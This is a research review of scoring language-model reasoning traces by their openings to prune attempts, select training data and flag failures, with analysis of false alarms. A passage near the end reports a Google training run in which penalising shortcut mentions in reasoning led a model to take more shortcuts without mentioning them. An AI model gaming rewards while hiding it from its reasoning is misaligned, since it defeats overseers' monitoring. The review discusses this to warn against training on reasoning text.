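| GSM8K, first 15% | Four models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | Mostly weak within questions | AUROC 0.50 to 0.62 |
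| AIME and GPQA-Diamond, first 1,000 tokens | Five reasoning models | None found within questions | Average AUROC 0.500 for token certainty |
| Competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, first 4,096 tokens | Two reasoning models, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Weak within questions | AUROC 0.52 to 0.55 for self-certainty |
| Synthetic logic questions, first 48 tokens | Two versions of one 2.6-billion-parameter model | Strong for one version within questions, unclear for the other | 74% and 57% of pairs ranked correctly |
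| Boolean satisfiability | Three models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | Weak until near the end | Useful warning for two of the three models |
| Programming problems with long traces | Several open models | Untested within questions | Pooled comparisons only |
| Long traces by the largest commercial models | Current systems | Untested within questions | Most developers hide the raw trace |
| Capability gap | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Can show difficulty, but cannot separate attempts | Nearly all continuations fail from the start |
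| Answer given with almost no reasoning | One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | Strong on two problems | Within-question AUROC 0.84 and 0.92 after four tokens |
| Attempt lost partway | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Untested on openings, probably weak | Median loss 70% to 75% of the way through |
| Near miss | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Untested on openings, probably very weak | Some continuations succeed from every cut |

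## Does selecting reasoning by its opening work in practice?

Several systems discard attempts based on their openings and report large savings with no loss of accuracy, even though a within-question AUROC of about 0.55 over the first few thousand tokens looks too low to be useful. Discarding attempts at random would achieve much of the same saving. The strongest results come from a small trained component that uses the model's internal states after 2,048 tokens. It works better than the earlier probe results would suggest.

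### The algorithm and its cost

Early pruning has four steps:

1. Sample N prefixes of k tokens each for the same question.
2. Give each prefix a score.
3. Finish the M prefixes with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Return the most common answer among the M finished attempts.

If a full attempt averages T tokens, the total cost is:

tokens = M × T + (N − M) × k

Liao and colleagues, who had found that a wrong first step often precedes a wrong answer, used this method with 512-token prefixes scored by a process reward model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, finishing 16 attempts instead of 64 reduces the tokens used for full attempts from 781,000 to about 195,000 per question. The 48 discarded prefixes add 25,000 tokens, bringing the total to 220,000, or 28% of the original number.

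Voting among 16 selected attempts was about as accurate as voting among all 64. The experiment covered four models and four question sets, three of them from mathematics competitions with 30 questions each. In ten of the twelve mathematics comparisons, both votes got the same number of questions right, and in the other two the vote among selected attempts got one more right. On the fourth set, GPQA-Diamond, the vote among selected attempts got two and four more questions right for two models, and one and four fewer for the other two.

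### Comparing with random selection

These results compare 16 selected attempts with all 64. But majority voting improves little after the first dozen or so attempts, so 16 attempts picked at random might have done equally well. They would also have taken slightly less compute, because the system wouldn't have generated prefixes only to discard them.

Random selection can reduce accuracy very little, as results from Ren and colleagues show. Across four mathematics competitions, a single attempt by Qwen3-8B was right 57.3% of the time. A majority vote was right 67.2% of the time with about 16 attempts and 68.2% with about 54. Dropping 70% of the attempts at random therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, or a third of a question on a 30-question set. A loss that small could easily go undetected in an experiment the size of the one Liao and colleagues ran.

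Their other tests do not establish whether the scores mattered. A reward model ten times larger made little difference, as one would expect if the scores contributed little. Prefixes of 256 tokens gave worse results than longer ones, which suggests that the scores did matter, but this comparison used only 90 questions.

Bi and colleagues used a better measure, the average accuracy of the attempts that a method keeps. Selecting attempts at random, or by a score that tracks only question difficulty, changes this average only by chance. A consistent rise therefore means that the score distinguishes better attempts from worse ones at the same question.

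They sampled 64 attempts per question from four models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, scored each attempt after 2,048 tokens and kept the best eight. Selecting with the reward model that Liao and colleagues had used raised average accuracy in eight of the 16 mathematics comparisons and lowered it in the other eight, for an average gain of 0.2 points. This test used longer prefixes and kept a smaller share of the attempts, both of which should make a useful signal easier to detect.

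Selection can also lower accuracy, since the most common way to start a problem may not be the right one. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that groups attempts by their first 256 tokens and finishes only the largest group. On AIME 2025, its accuracy fell from 76.7% to 66.7%, or from 23 to 20 questions out of 30.

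### A trained token that scores openings

Bi and colleagues built their own scorer, called STOP ("Super Token for Pruning"). They trained it on continuations, so its target is the success rate V of a prefix rather than the outcome of a single attempt.

To create the training data, the researchers had each model make 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 older AIME problems and at each of the GPQA questions outside the Diamond subset. They dropped problems with fewer than four or more than 28 correct attempts. They kept the first 2,048 tokens of each remaining attempt as a prefix, sampled 32 continuations from it, and labeled the prefix with the share of continuations that were correct.

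The smallest model needed 23,264 labelled prefixes, which required about 740,000 continuations. Producing the data took 38 to 76 hours on eight H100 processors, depending on the model. A developer has to do this only once for each model.

The scorer itself adds three parts to the model, whose original weights stay fixed:

- **New tokens.** The system appends a few special tokens to the end of the prefix. As the model processes them, it can draw on its stored internal states for the whole prefix, so it does not have to read the text again.
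- **An adapter.** This small set of extra weights is active only while the model processes the new tokens.
- **A classifier.** It turns the hidden state at the last new token into a predicted success rate.

Training minimizes the same kind of loss as for a correctness probe, but with these shares as labels instead of 0 or 1.

The table shows how much each method changed the average accuracy of the kept attempts, in percentage points. The mathematics column shows averages over 16 comparisons, and the GPQA-Diamond column shows averages over four. DeepConf is a certainty score described below.

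| Scoring method | Mathematics | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Drop attempts that resemble others | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| Process reward model | +0.2 | not tested |
| Process reward model, retrained on STOP's labels | +1.2 | not tested |
| DeepConf | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| STOP | +3.8 | +10.9 |

STOP improved accuracy in all 20 comparisons. Average accuracy rose from 30.10% to 37.92% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, and from 70.99% to 75.42% for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025. Each mathematics figure is based on about 240 kept attempts, so chance could shift a single result by about two points, but it would not produce gains in all 20.

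Retraining the reward model on the labels raised its average gain from 0.2 to 1.2 points, so the labels explain part of STOP's success. On AIME 2024 with the smallest model, the retrained reward model reached 37.50%, close to STOP's score, so in that case the text of the opening contained most of the useful information. STOP did clearly better in most other cases, which suggests that the internal states provide useful information that the reward model doesn't extract from the text.

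Several differences could explain why STOP found a signal within questions when Bulut's probe found almost none. STOP reads up to four times as many tokens, and it learns from success rates rather than single outcomes. Its adapter also seems to matter. When Bi and colleagues removed it and trained only a linear classifier, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 31.67%, barely above the 30.10% without pruning. With the adapter, accuracy was 36.67%. A linear probe may therefore miss information that the model can extract with further processing.

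STOP may also be predicting length. Based on its token totals, the attempts it kept from the smallest model on AIME 2024 averaged about 11,200 tokens, compared with 12,200 for all attempts. That model had a limit of 16,384 tokens, so part of the gain may come from avoiding attempts that would reach the limit before finishing.

Voting should also be more accurate when the attempts are better. With equal computation, STOP raised the voting accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90%. In a competition that allowed tool use and gave five hours for 50 problems, GPT-OSS-120B scored 39 without pruning and 42 or 43 with it. This is encouraging for a larger model, but a difference of three or four problems could be partly luck.

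How many attempts should a system keep? Bi and colleagues fitted a formula to their results:

N / M = 11,700 × C^0.46 × k^0.40 / T^4.55

C is the total budget, and C, k and T are all in units of 1,024 tokens. For traces of 8,650 tokens, a 2,048-token prefix and a budget of 158,000 tokens, the formula gives about one in ten as the share of attempts to keep. That share is smaller with a larger budget or a longer prefix.

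The formula comes from one small model on two question sets, so the exponent for trace length depends on only two typical lengths. The formula does not extend well to longer traces. For Qwen3-8B's 18,500-token traces, with a 4,096-token prefix and a budget of a million tokens, it gives an N / M of 0.92, which would mean finishing more attempts than were started.

### Why STOP gains most on GPQA-Diamond

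STOP's average gain on GPQA-Diamond was almost three times its gain on mathematics. Bi and colleagues point out that GPQA solutions are shorter, so a fixed prefix covers more of the reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B averaged about 4,300 tokens per attempt on GPQA-Diamond, so a 2,048-token prefix covers 47% of an average attempt. On AIME 2025 it averaged about 10,500 tokens, and the same prefix covers 19%.

Trace length cannot fully explain the gains. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the largest gain, 15.3 points, although its prefixes covered only 24% of an average GPQA trace. Prefixes of the same length covered 17% of its AIME 2024 traces, where the gain was about half as large.

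The answer options may also help STOP predict which attempts will succeed. Bi and colleagues examined which earlier tokens influence the score and found that STOP consistently attends to the letters A to D, along with words such as "Hmm" and "Wait". In one low-scoring attempt, much of the attention went to an early "B", which they interpret as a penalty for settling too soon. But an adapter trained on science questions may also have learned something about which answers are likely to be right, and could then score the option the model is leaning toward without judging the reasoning. This would be harder in competition mathematics, where the opening rarely contains the final number.

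Multiple choice alone does not seem to produce such large gains. When a 7-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that STOP was not trained on, pruning raised its average accuracy from 73.73% to 77.23%, a gain close to those on mathematics.

Unlike the ZebraLogic puzzles, the GPQA-Diamond questions come from the same collection as some of the training data. The shared source may have helped, but the mathematics results suggest that familiarity with it matters little. The average gain was 4.8 points on AIME 2024 and 3.4 on AIME 2025, compared with 3.5 and 3.6 on two competitions that were not in the training data.

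The exact size of the GPQA gain is also uncertain. The smallest model with STOP scores 48.42% in the main results but 41.73% in a later comparison with apparently the same settings. Both scores are well above the 33.08% without pruning. A useful follow-up would remove attempts whose openings already favor an answer option and measure how much of the gain remains.

### Why a weak signal can change a close vote

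STOP needs training for each model. Ren and colleagues instead used certainty scores that can be computed from any open model, although these are much weaker. Their method, Prefix-Guided Sampling, relies on voting to amplify small advantages.

Count each vote for the right answer as +1, each vote for the most common wrong answer as −1, and every other vote as 0. Let μ be the average of these values and σ their standard deviation. With M independent attempts, the chance that the right answer wins is approximately:

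P(right answer wins) ≈ Φ(√M × μ / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 as its input grows. Adding attempts makes the vote more reliable if μ is positive, but makes the wrong answer more likely to win if μ is negative.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question half the time and the same wrong answer the other half. Then μ is 0, and the vote is right half the time no matter how many attempts the model makes. Now suppose a score has a within-question AUROC of 0.54, about what DeepConf achieved on the first 4,096 tokens of Qwen3-8B's mathematics traces. If the scores follow a normal distribution for both right and wrong attempts, keeping the top 30% raises the share of right attempts from 50% to about 54%. That makes μ about 0.08, and a vote among 36 of the kept attempts would be right about 68% of the time.

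The same selection would hardly matter if the model were right 80% or 20% of the time, because the result of the vote would already be nearly certain. Ren and colleagues found this pattern with 200 attempts per question by Qwen3-8B. Weighting the votes by confidence changed accuracy mainly on questions where the right answer and the leading wrong answer were nearly tied.

In that experiment, confidence scores from full traces raised accuracy by 1.71 points on average. Scores from only the first 4,096 tokens, about 22% of a trace, raised it by 0.91 points, or 53% as much. The model still finished all 200 attempts before the vote, so scoring only the openings did not save the computation needed to generate the rest of each trace.

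The test of the full method compares it with finishing every attempt, using the same amount of computation for both. The system generates the first 4,096 tokens of each attempt, then finishes only the 30% with the highest confidence. With a million tokens, Qwen3-8B can generate about 54 full attempts, or start 119 and finish 36 of them.

The table shows average accuracy on the four mathematics competitions. In the two columns on the right, the finished attempts are ranked by their DeepConf scores, and higher-ranked attempts get more weight in the vote.

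| Model and budget per question | Plain majority vote | Vote weighted by DeepConf | Weighted vote with early pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 100,000 tokens | 64.7% | 65.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,000,000 tokens | 68.2% | 70.4% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, 100,000 tokens | 54.7% | 56.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, 1,000,000 tokens | 59.1% | 61.6% | 62.8% |

Early pruning raised the weighted vote's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The gains and the question sets are small, but each result averages 100 random draws from a pool of 512 attempts per question, so the gains do not depend on one lucky sample. Early pruning also matched the accuracy of the unpruned vote with fewer tokens in 54 of 60 combinations of model, question set, score and voting rule, and with less than half as many tokens in 27 of them.

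On GPQA-Diamond the benefit was less reliable. With 300,000 tokens and the same voting rule, early pruning slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy, from 70.12% to 69.95%, and raised the smaller model's from 61.47% to 62.18%. Pruning can also reduce accuracy when the budget is small. One voting rule counts only the top 10% of attempts, which leaves a single vote at 100,000 tokens, so voting cannot amplify a weak signal.

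Finishing fewer attempts can save time even when it doesn't reduce the number of tokens. On four processors, a whole test run took 58.5 minutes with 32 full attempts per question. Starting 80 attempts and finishing 24 reduced this to 40.6 minutes, although it used 8% more tokens. Processors handle many short prefixes efficiently in parallel, while a few very long attempts can delay the entire run.

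### Scores that work better after the opening

DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), measures how strongly the model favors one next token. For the m most likely candidates at each position, with probabilities p₁ to p_m, the score is:

confidence = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_m) / m

Two candidates with probabilities of 0.5 each give a score of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. A high score therefore means the alternatives are very unlikely. The score for an attempt is the average over all or some of its tokens, and a system can use it to weight votes or discard attempts.

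DeepConf works much better on the end of a trace than on the start. On mathematics traces by Qwen3-8B, Ren and colleagues measured a within-question AUROC of 0.54 for the first 4,096 tokens and 0.73 for the last 2,048. Bi and colleagues' test after 2,048 tokens is consistent with this, since DeepConf slightly improved the attempts kept from the two smallest models on mathematics but lowered accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B on all four competitions.

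Even at the end of a trace, higher confidence can mean that an answer is more likely to be wrong. Iwase and colleagues applied DeepConf to the final tokens of finished attempts. On AIME 2025, the within-question AUROC was 0.70 for GPT-OSS-120B but 0.42 for Ministral3-14B. Ministral3-14B also stayed below 0.43 on the other three question sets, so its more confident attempts were more often wrong. Developers should check whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers on each model before using it to discard attempts.

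Iwase and colleagues propose a different score, prefix consistency, that does not use token probabilities. After the model finishes an attempt, the system cuts the trace at 75% of its length, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether the answer is the same. Right answers recurred more often than wrong ones. On a set of olympiad-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones.

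Those rates correspond to a within-question AUROC of 0.72 under the formula for yes-or-no verdicts. In 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set, prefix consistency had the highest AUROC of the scores tested. The researchers then used it to weight the vote. In the strongest version, an answer that appears in both endings gets one vote, and an answer that appears in only one gets an eighth of a vote.

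A simplified case shows how this can overturn a majority. Suppose a question has only two possible answers. When the two endings disagree, each answer gets an eighth of a vote, so the disagreement cancels out. Only repeated answers affect the result. With enough attempts, the right answer wins if

p × r_right > (1 − p) × r_wrong

where p is the pass rate and the two r values are the rates of repetition. With 66.0% and 22.3%, the right answer wins whenever the pass rate is above 25%, while an ordinary majority vote needs more than 50%. The real threshold is probably higher on hard questions, because models repeat their right answers less often on them.

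Across the 20 combinations, the weighted vote came close to ordinary voting's best accuracy with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. The saving shrinks or disappears when a single attempt is already nearly as accurate as a vote. On AIME 2025, Nemotron3-30B needed more tokens with the weighted vote than with ordinary voting.

Prefix consistency needs a finished attempt, and its prefix contains three quarters of the trace, so it does not judge reasoning by its opening. It saves computation because each vote is more informative and fewer attempts are needed. It also requires a model that can continue from its own raw trace, which rules out most commercial models.

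### Choosing training data by its opening

Developers also select traces to train other models. They often have a strong "teacher" model write solutions, then train a smaller "student" model to imitate them. Traces can be tens of thousands of tokens long, so choosing good ones from their openings would save a lot of computation.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* that the openings are enough for this purpose. "Quality" here means usefulness for training, specifically that the examples are difficult and varied, not that their answers are correct. The study could not test whether an opening predicts a right or wrong answer, because its two collections, one medical and one mathematical, had already excluded traces with wrong answers.

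Their method looks at the student model's loss, which is the sum of −log p over the tokens in a passage. The loss is high when the student finds the text hard to predict. The selection has two main stages:

1. **Difficulty, from the first 100 tokens.** The researchers add random noise to the student's weights until its loss is two to three times higher than usual. They then discard the group of examples with the lower loss. On the medical questions, this loss matched another model's difficulty ratings better than the length of the trace did.
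2. **Variety, from the first 1,000 tokens.** They measure the loss under several altered versions of the student, shifted in the direction that training would take it. Examples with similar patterns of loss should have similar effects on training, so the method groups them and draws a few from each group.

The first stage works because the opening of a trace, as in the probe experiments, carries much information about the question. Teacher models usually begin by restating the problem, and on the medical questions this restatement averaged 95 tokens, so a measure based on the first 100 tokens reveals little about how the solution will go.

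A Qwen student trained on 1,000 selected medical examples averaged 1.1 points higher accuracy on ten benchmarks than one trained with the next-best selection method. For a Llama student, the difference was 1.7 points. On the mathematics collection, selection required processing 91% fewer tokens than methods that use complete traces. In the medical experiment with Qwen, removing all the selection steps lowered accuracy from 57.69% to 54.09%. The difficulty filter accounted for 0.93 points of that drop.

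To find the direction of training, the researchers needed a student already trained on complete traces, which meant generating all of those traces first. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) later removed most of this work in *From Weeks to Hours*. They trained a small adapter for only a few hundred steps and used it to estimate the important directions. The teacher then wrote 100 tokens for every question and 1,000 tokens for those that passed the difficulty filter, and completed only the traces that the method selected.

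A student model trained on 5,000 mathematics examples chosen this way matched OpenThinker-7B, which had trained on 89,000 examples, and the whole process was 53 times faster. With 7,500 examples, the student was 2.5% more accurate. On medical questions, training on 1,000 examples came within 0.6% of training on the full set of about 23,000.

The mathematics comparison does not isolate the effect of selection, because the two sets of traces came from different teachers. The smaller set came from QwQ-32B and the larger from DeepSeek-R1. Jin and colleagues chose QwQ-32B because its restatements of problems were the easiest for the student to predict. A student may learn more from a teacher whose style is familiar, whichever examples it trains on.

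## What goes wrong when an answer is judged by its opening?

Suppose a detector reads the opening of each attempt and flags 80% of the attempts that would fail and 20% of those that would succeed. By the formula for yes-or-no verdicts, its AUROC is 0.80, far above the within-question figures of about 0.55 for the first 4,096 tokens of competition mathematics. The share of flagged attempts that would have been right still depends heavily on the pass rate p:

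share right among flagged = 0.2p / (0.2p + 0.8(1 − p))

The table applies this to 1,000 attempts.

| Pass rate | Right attempts flagged | Wrong attempts flagged | Share of flagged attempts that were going to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 560 | 10% |
| 60% | 120 | 320 | 27% |
| 90% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 97% | 194 | 24 | 89% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but as the model improves, there are fewer failures to catch and more correct answers to flag by mistake. Above a pass rate of 80%, most flags are false alarms, and the best current models score well above that on AIME.

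Real detectors are weaker. Lee and colleagues built a classifier of sentence openings that had an AUROC of 0.645 on AIME after the first tenth of a trace. A yes-or-no detector with that AUROC might flag 60% of wrong attempts and 31% of right ones. The models in their data got 86.4% of AIME attempts right, so about 77% of the flagged attempts would have been right.

A detection rate alone therefore doesn't show how many flags are false alarms. Sourav and Balwani flagged 80.2% of Llama3-8B's wrong traces on logic puzzles. With 60% of all traces right, false alarms would make up 27% of the flags if the system also flagged a fifth of the right traces, and 53% if it flagged three fifths.

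### Ranking attempts or rejecting an answer

A false alarm does little harm when other attempts at the same question remain. For example, a model might make ten attempts and get six right. If the system drops three right ones and two wrong ones, three of the remaining five are right and the majority vote still succeeds. If the model makes only one attempt and the system wrongly rejects it, the user loses the right answer.

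Rejecting an answer outright makes sense only when a wrong answer does enough harm. At a pass rate of 90%, the detector in the table blocks 180 right answers to stop 80 wrong ones, so rejection is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a right answer does good. At a pass rate of 60%, rejection is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only half as much harm as a right one does good.

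Restarting after a flag is safer, provided that the detector can tell apart attempts at the same question. Suppose the 80% and 20% rates hold within a question, and the system replaces each flagged attempt with one fresh attempt that it does not check. Accuracy then rises by

gain = p(1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.2)

This is 14 points at a pass rate of 60%, 5 points at 90% and less than 2 points at 97%. Each restart wastes only the discarded opening, so even a small gain may be worth having.

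If the detector only recognizes hard questions, restarting doesn't help, because a fresh attempt at a flagged question succeeds no more often than the flagged attempt would have. Pooled AUROC can be high whether the detector recognizes failing attempts or only hard questions, so a developer who relies on it may spend compute on restarts that don't improve accuracy.

### Recoveries and late failures

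A detector that correctly identifies a faulty opening can still mispredict the answer if the reasoning later recovers, as would happen at cut C in the counting problem from the first section. The experiments with failed openings showed that such recoveries are common enough to matter.

A training label based on a single attempt can misjudge an opening. A sound opening counts as bad if the attempt goes wrong later, and a flawed one counts as good if a later step corrects it. Bi and colleagues measured the effect by training their scorer, STOP, on one continuation per opening instead of 32. On AIME 2024, the average accuracy of the kept attempts fell from 36.67% to 35.42%, and voting accuracy fell from 16 of 30 questions to 14. On GPQA-Diamond, both measures fell by less than a point. The differences are small, but both measures were higher with 32 continuations on both benchmarks.

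Signs of self-correction also do not show that a model will abandon a poor plan. Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 1,294 passages from GPQA-Diamond traces in which a model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, no". The model was rechecking a single fact or calculation in 85.4% of these passages and gave up its overall strategy in only 1.6%.

The opposite mistake is to trust an attempt because it began well. At a pass rate of 60%, the detector in the table accepts 560 attempts, 80 of which fail. A model may also make its decisive error long after the opening, too late for an early check to find it.

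Bi and colleagues suggest checking more than once, for example by reducing 64 attempts to 32 and then to 16 as the traces grow, but they have not tested this. Later checks would be based on more of the reasoning, but each would also wrongly reject some correct attempts. If a correct attempt has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

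### Confident openings and rare successes

Lee and colleagues compared assertive and tentative moves and showed that preferring confident writing works on easy questions but can fail on hard ones. On hard questions, the share of assertive moves was higher than that of tentative ones by 30.4 percentage points in correct traces and 34.9 in incorrect ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Toward the end of these traces, drawing conclusions was more common in incorrect attempts, while considering other possibilities was more common in correct ones.

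A detector trained mostly on easy questions could therefore learn a preference that is useless on hard ones, where help is most needed. This matters especially when very few attempts at a question are correct. Suppose two of 64 attempts would succeed and the system finishes only eight. If the detector's scores are no better than chance, the system will drop both correct attempts 76% of the time.

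With majority voting, two right attempts would probably have lost anyway. But some tasks come with a reliable check, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a theorem, and then a single right attempt is enough. A system that can afford to finish all 64 attempts would solve the question, while the pruned one would usually miss it. (If the budget allows only eight, the score has done no harm compared with picking at random.)

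STOP's training data leave out very hard problems that the model rarely solved, so the scorer learned nothing from the openings of those rare successes. It may still recognize such openings, but its average gains do not show that it does.

Pruning with other scores seems more likely to lower accuracy on hard questions. On HMMT 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics competitions in the same study, all three rival methods kept GPT-OSS-20B attempts that were 1.9 to 2.7 points less accurate than the unpruned average, while those STOP kept were 4.8 points more accurate. Any one of the three drops could be due to chance.

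### Moving a detector to another model or task

A warning sign learned from one model can have the opposite meaning in another. Sourav and Balwani compared wrong traces by OLMo2-13B with right traces by Qwen3-14B on the same logic puzzles. Checking made up 74% of the sentences in OLMo's wrong traces and 49% in Qwen's right ones. A detector built from this comparison would therefore treat heavy checking as a sign of a wrong trace.

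Among OLMo's own attempts, however, checking made up 80% of sentences in the right ones and 73% in the wrong ones, so the detector would tend to flag the better attempts. OLMo checked heavily in both, and comparing two models had made this look like a sign of failure. Only backtracking was clearly more common in wrong traces for all three models the researchers examined this way.

The relationship between trace length and correctness can reverse between tasks. Lee and colleagues fitted a rule that predicts correctness from the length of the full trace. When they fitted it to six question sets together, its within-question AUROC on programming problems was 0.426, worse than guessing. Fitting it to the programming problems alone raised the AUROC to 0.574. The two numbers add up to 1 because the two fitted rules rank the same attempts in opposite orders.

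A detector may also identify a failure afterward but give almost no warning of it. On puzzles with no solution, Sourav and Balwani could separate right from wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.91, even after they removed features related to the answer. When they used only the sentences before the answer, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance.

The few direct transfer tests give more support to moving a detector between tasks than between models. STOP improved results on logic puzzles after training on mathematics and science, and a probe trained on MATH also worked on GSM8K, but each detector was used with the same model in training and testing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their features transfer only partly between models. STOP can't be moved directly to a new model because its adapter fits one model's weights.

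Even a new version of the same model can make a threshold obsolete. Sourav and Balwani set separate thresholds for each model, using that model's correct traces, and adjusted the features for puzzle difficulty. To do the same, a developer needs new attempts and an answer key for every new combination of model and task.

### Graders who read only the start

Graders are tempted to stop reading long traces early. The average Qwen3-8B trace on competition mathematics has about 18,500 tokens, or roughly 14,000 words, which takes about an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The first 500 tokens take less than two minutes. An automatic grader also misses the later part of a trace if a developer shortens its input to save computation.

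Someone who reads only the start mostly sees the model restate the question and choose a plan. They may also give too much weight to presentation, as the language-model judges did when irrelevant facts appeared in the first lines.

Careful presentation is a poor guide to correctness. In one prompt, Sourav and Balwani told the model that an overseer was checking whether its reasoning looked careful. In another, they said the important thing was to appear attentive and methodical. Under both prompts, Llama3-70B claimed more often that an unsolvable puzzle had a solution. They did not test whether those traces would persuade a grader, but the result shows that asking for careful-looking work can make the answers worse.

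Programs that grade final answers can introduce errors too. One trace that Lee and colleagues print looks for the integer roots of

x⁴ + 5x³ + 9x² − x − 14 = 0

and concludes that they are 1 and −2. That is correct: both values satisfy the equation, and the remaining factor, x² + 4x + 7, has no real roots. Yet the paper labels the attempt as incorrect. The model's final answer may have differed from its trace, or the grading program may have misread the format. In the second case, a detector that approved of this trace would count as wrong, and one trained on the label would learn to distrust good work.

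### Scoring openings in training

Bi and colleagues propose using STOP during reinforcement learning to cut off unpromising attempts, so that more computation goes to useful ones. They have not tested this. Early pruning during training also carries risks that early pruning at inference does not, because training changes the model that writes the openings.

Judging an attempt by its opening can cut off a rare success, which would have had a strong influence on the model. The training method behind DeepSeek-R1 takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for attempts at the same question, and divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in 16 is right, its adjusted reward is nearly 4, compared with 1 for each right attempt when half are right. If the scorer cuts off the only right attempt, the rest all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

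The model would also get less practice at recovering from bad openings. Training on failed openings made a small model much less dependent on a good start, and a system that discards those openings would lose this benefit. The resulting model might write better openings on average but be worse at recovering from a bad one.

The most serious risk is that the model learns to raise its score without improving its answers. If a low score lowers the reward, any habit that raises the score will become more common, whether or not it helps. A text-based scorer that gives high scores to plans and checks could reward openings that announce both but lead to the same mistakes as before. Sun and colleagues instead rewarded an opening by how many continuations reached the right answer, which is harder to exploit because the answers have to improve.

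There is no published test of this with openings, but Google has described a close analogy. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts fell by accident on the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results:

- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
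- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track the real number, the number of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought its behavior was improving. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the decline in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

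The analogy is imperfect, because a penalty for visible shortcuts encourages the model to omit something, while a score for promising openings encourages it to add something. In both cases the text can change while the behavior it is supposed to indicate stays the same. The risk may be greater for models that can deliberately control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are generally better at this than OpenAI's.

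If a model learned to solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, any judge of an opening would also have less to read.

### A checklist for early scores

Anyone who reports an early score should:

- Give the prefix length in tokens, the average trace length, the pass rate, and the share of attempts that reached the token limit or had already stated an answer.
- Report the within-question AUROC for each model separately, with its interval and the number of questions that had both right and wrong attempts.
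- Compare the score with a question-only baseline, with trace length, and with a random choice of the same number of attempts.
- Report the shares of right and wrong attempts flagged, and show how both change with the threshold. Sourav and Balwani list false alarms and sensitivity to the threshold among the things their own evaluation still lacks.
- Show results for the hardest questions separately, including how often the system drops every right attempt.
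- Check a sample of the right and wrong labels by hand.

Anyone who uses one should:

- Test it on the exact model and task, and test it again after every model update.
- Recalculate the share of false alarms whenever the pass rate changes.
- Finish a random sample of the rejected attempts, since the system otherwise never finds out which of them were right. About 300 are enough to estimate a false-alarm share of 27% to within five points.
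- Respond to a low score with a restart, more attempts or a stronger model before refusing to answer.
- Keep the score out of the training reward. If it does affect training, sample continuations regularly to check that higher-scoring openings still lead to more right answers.
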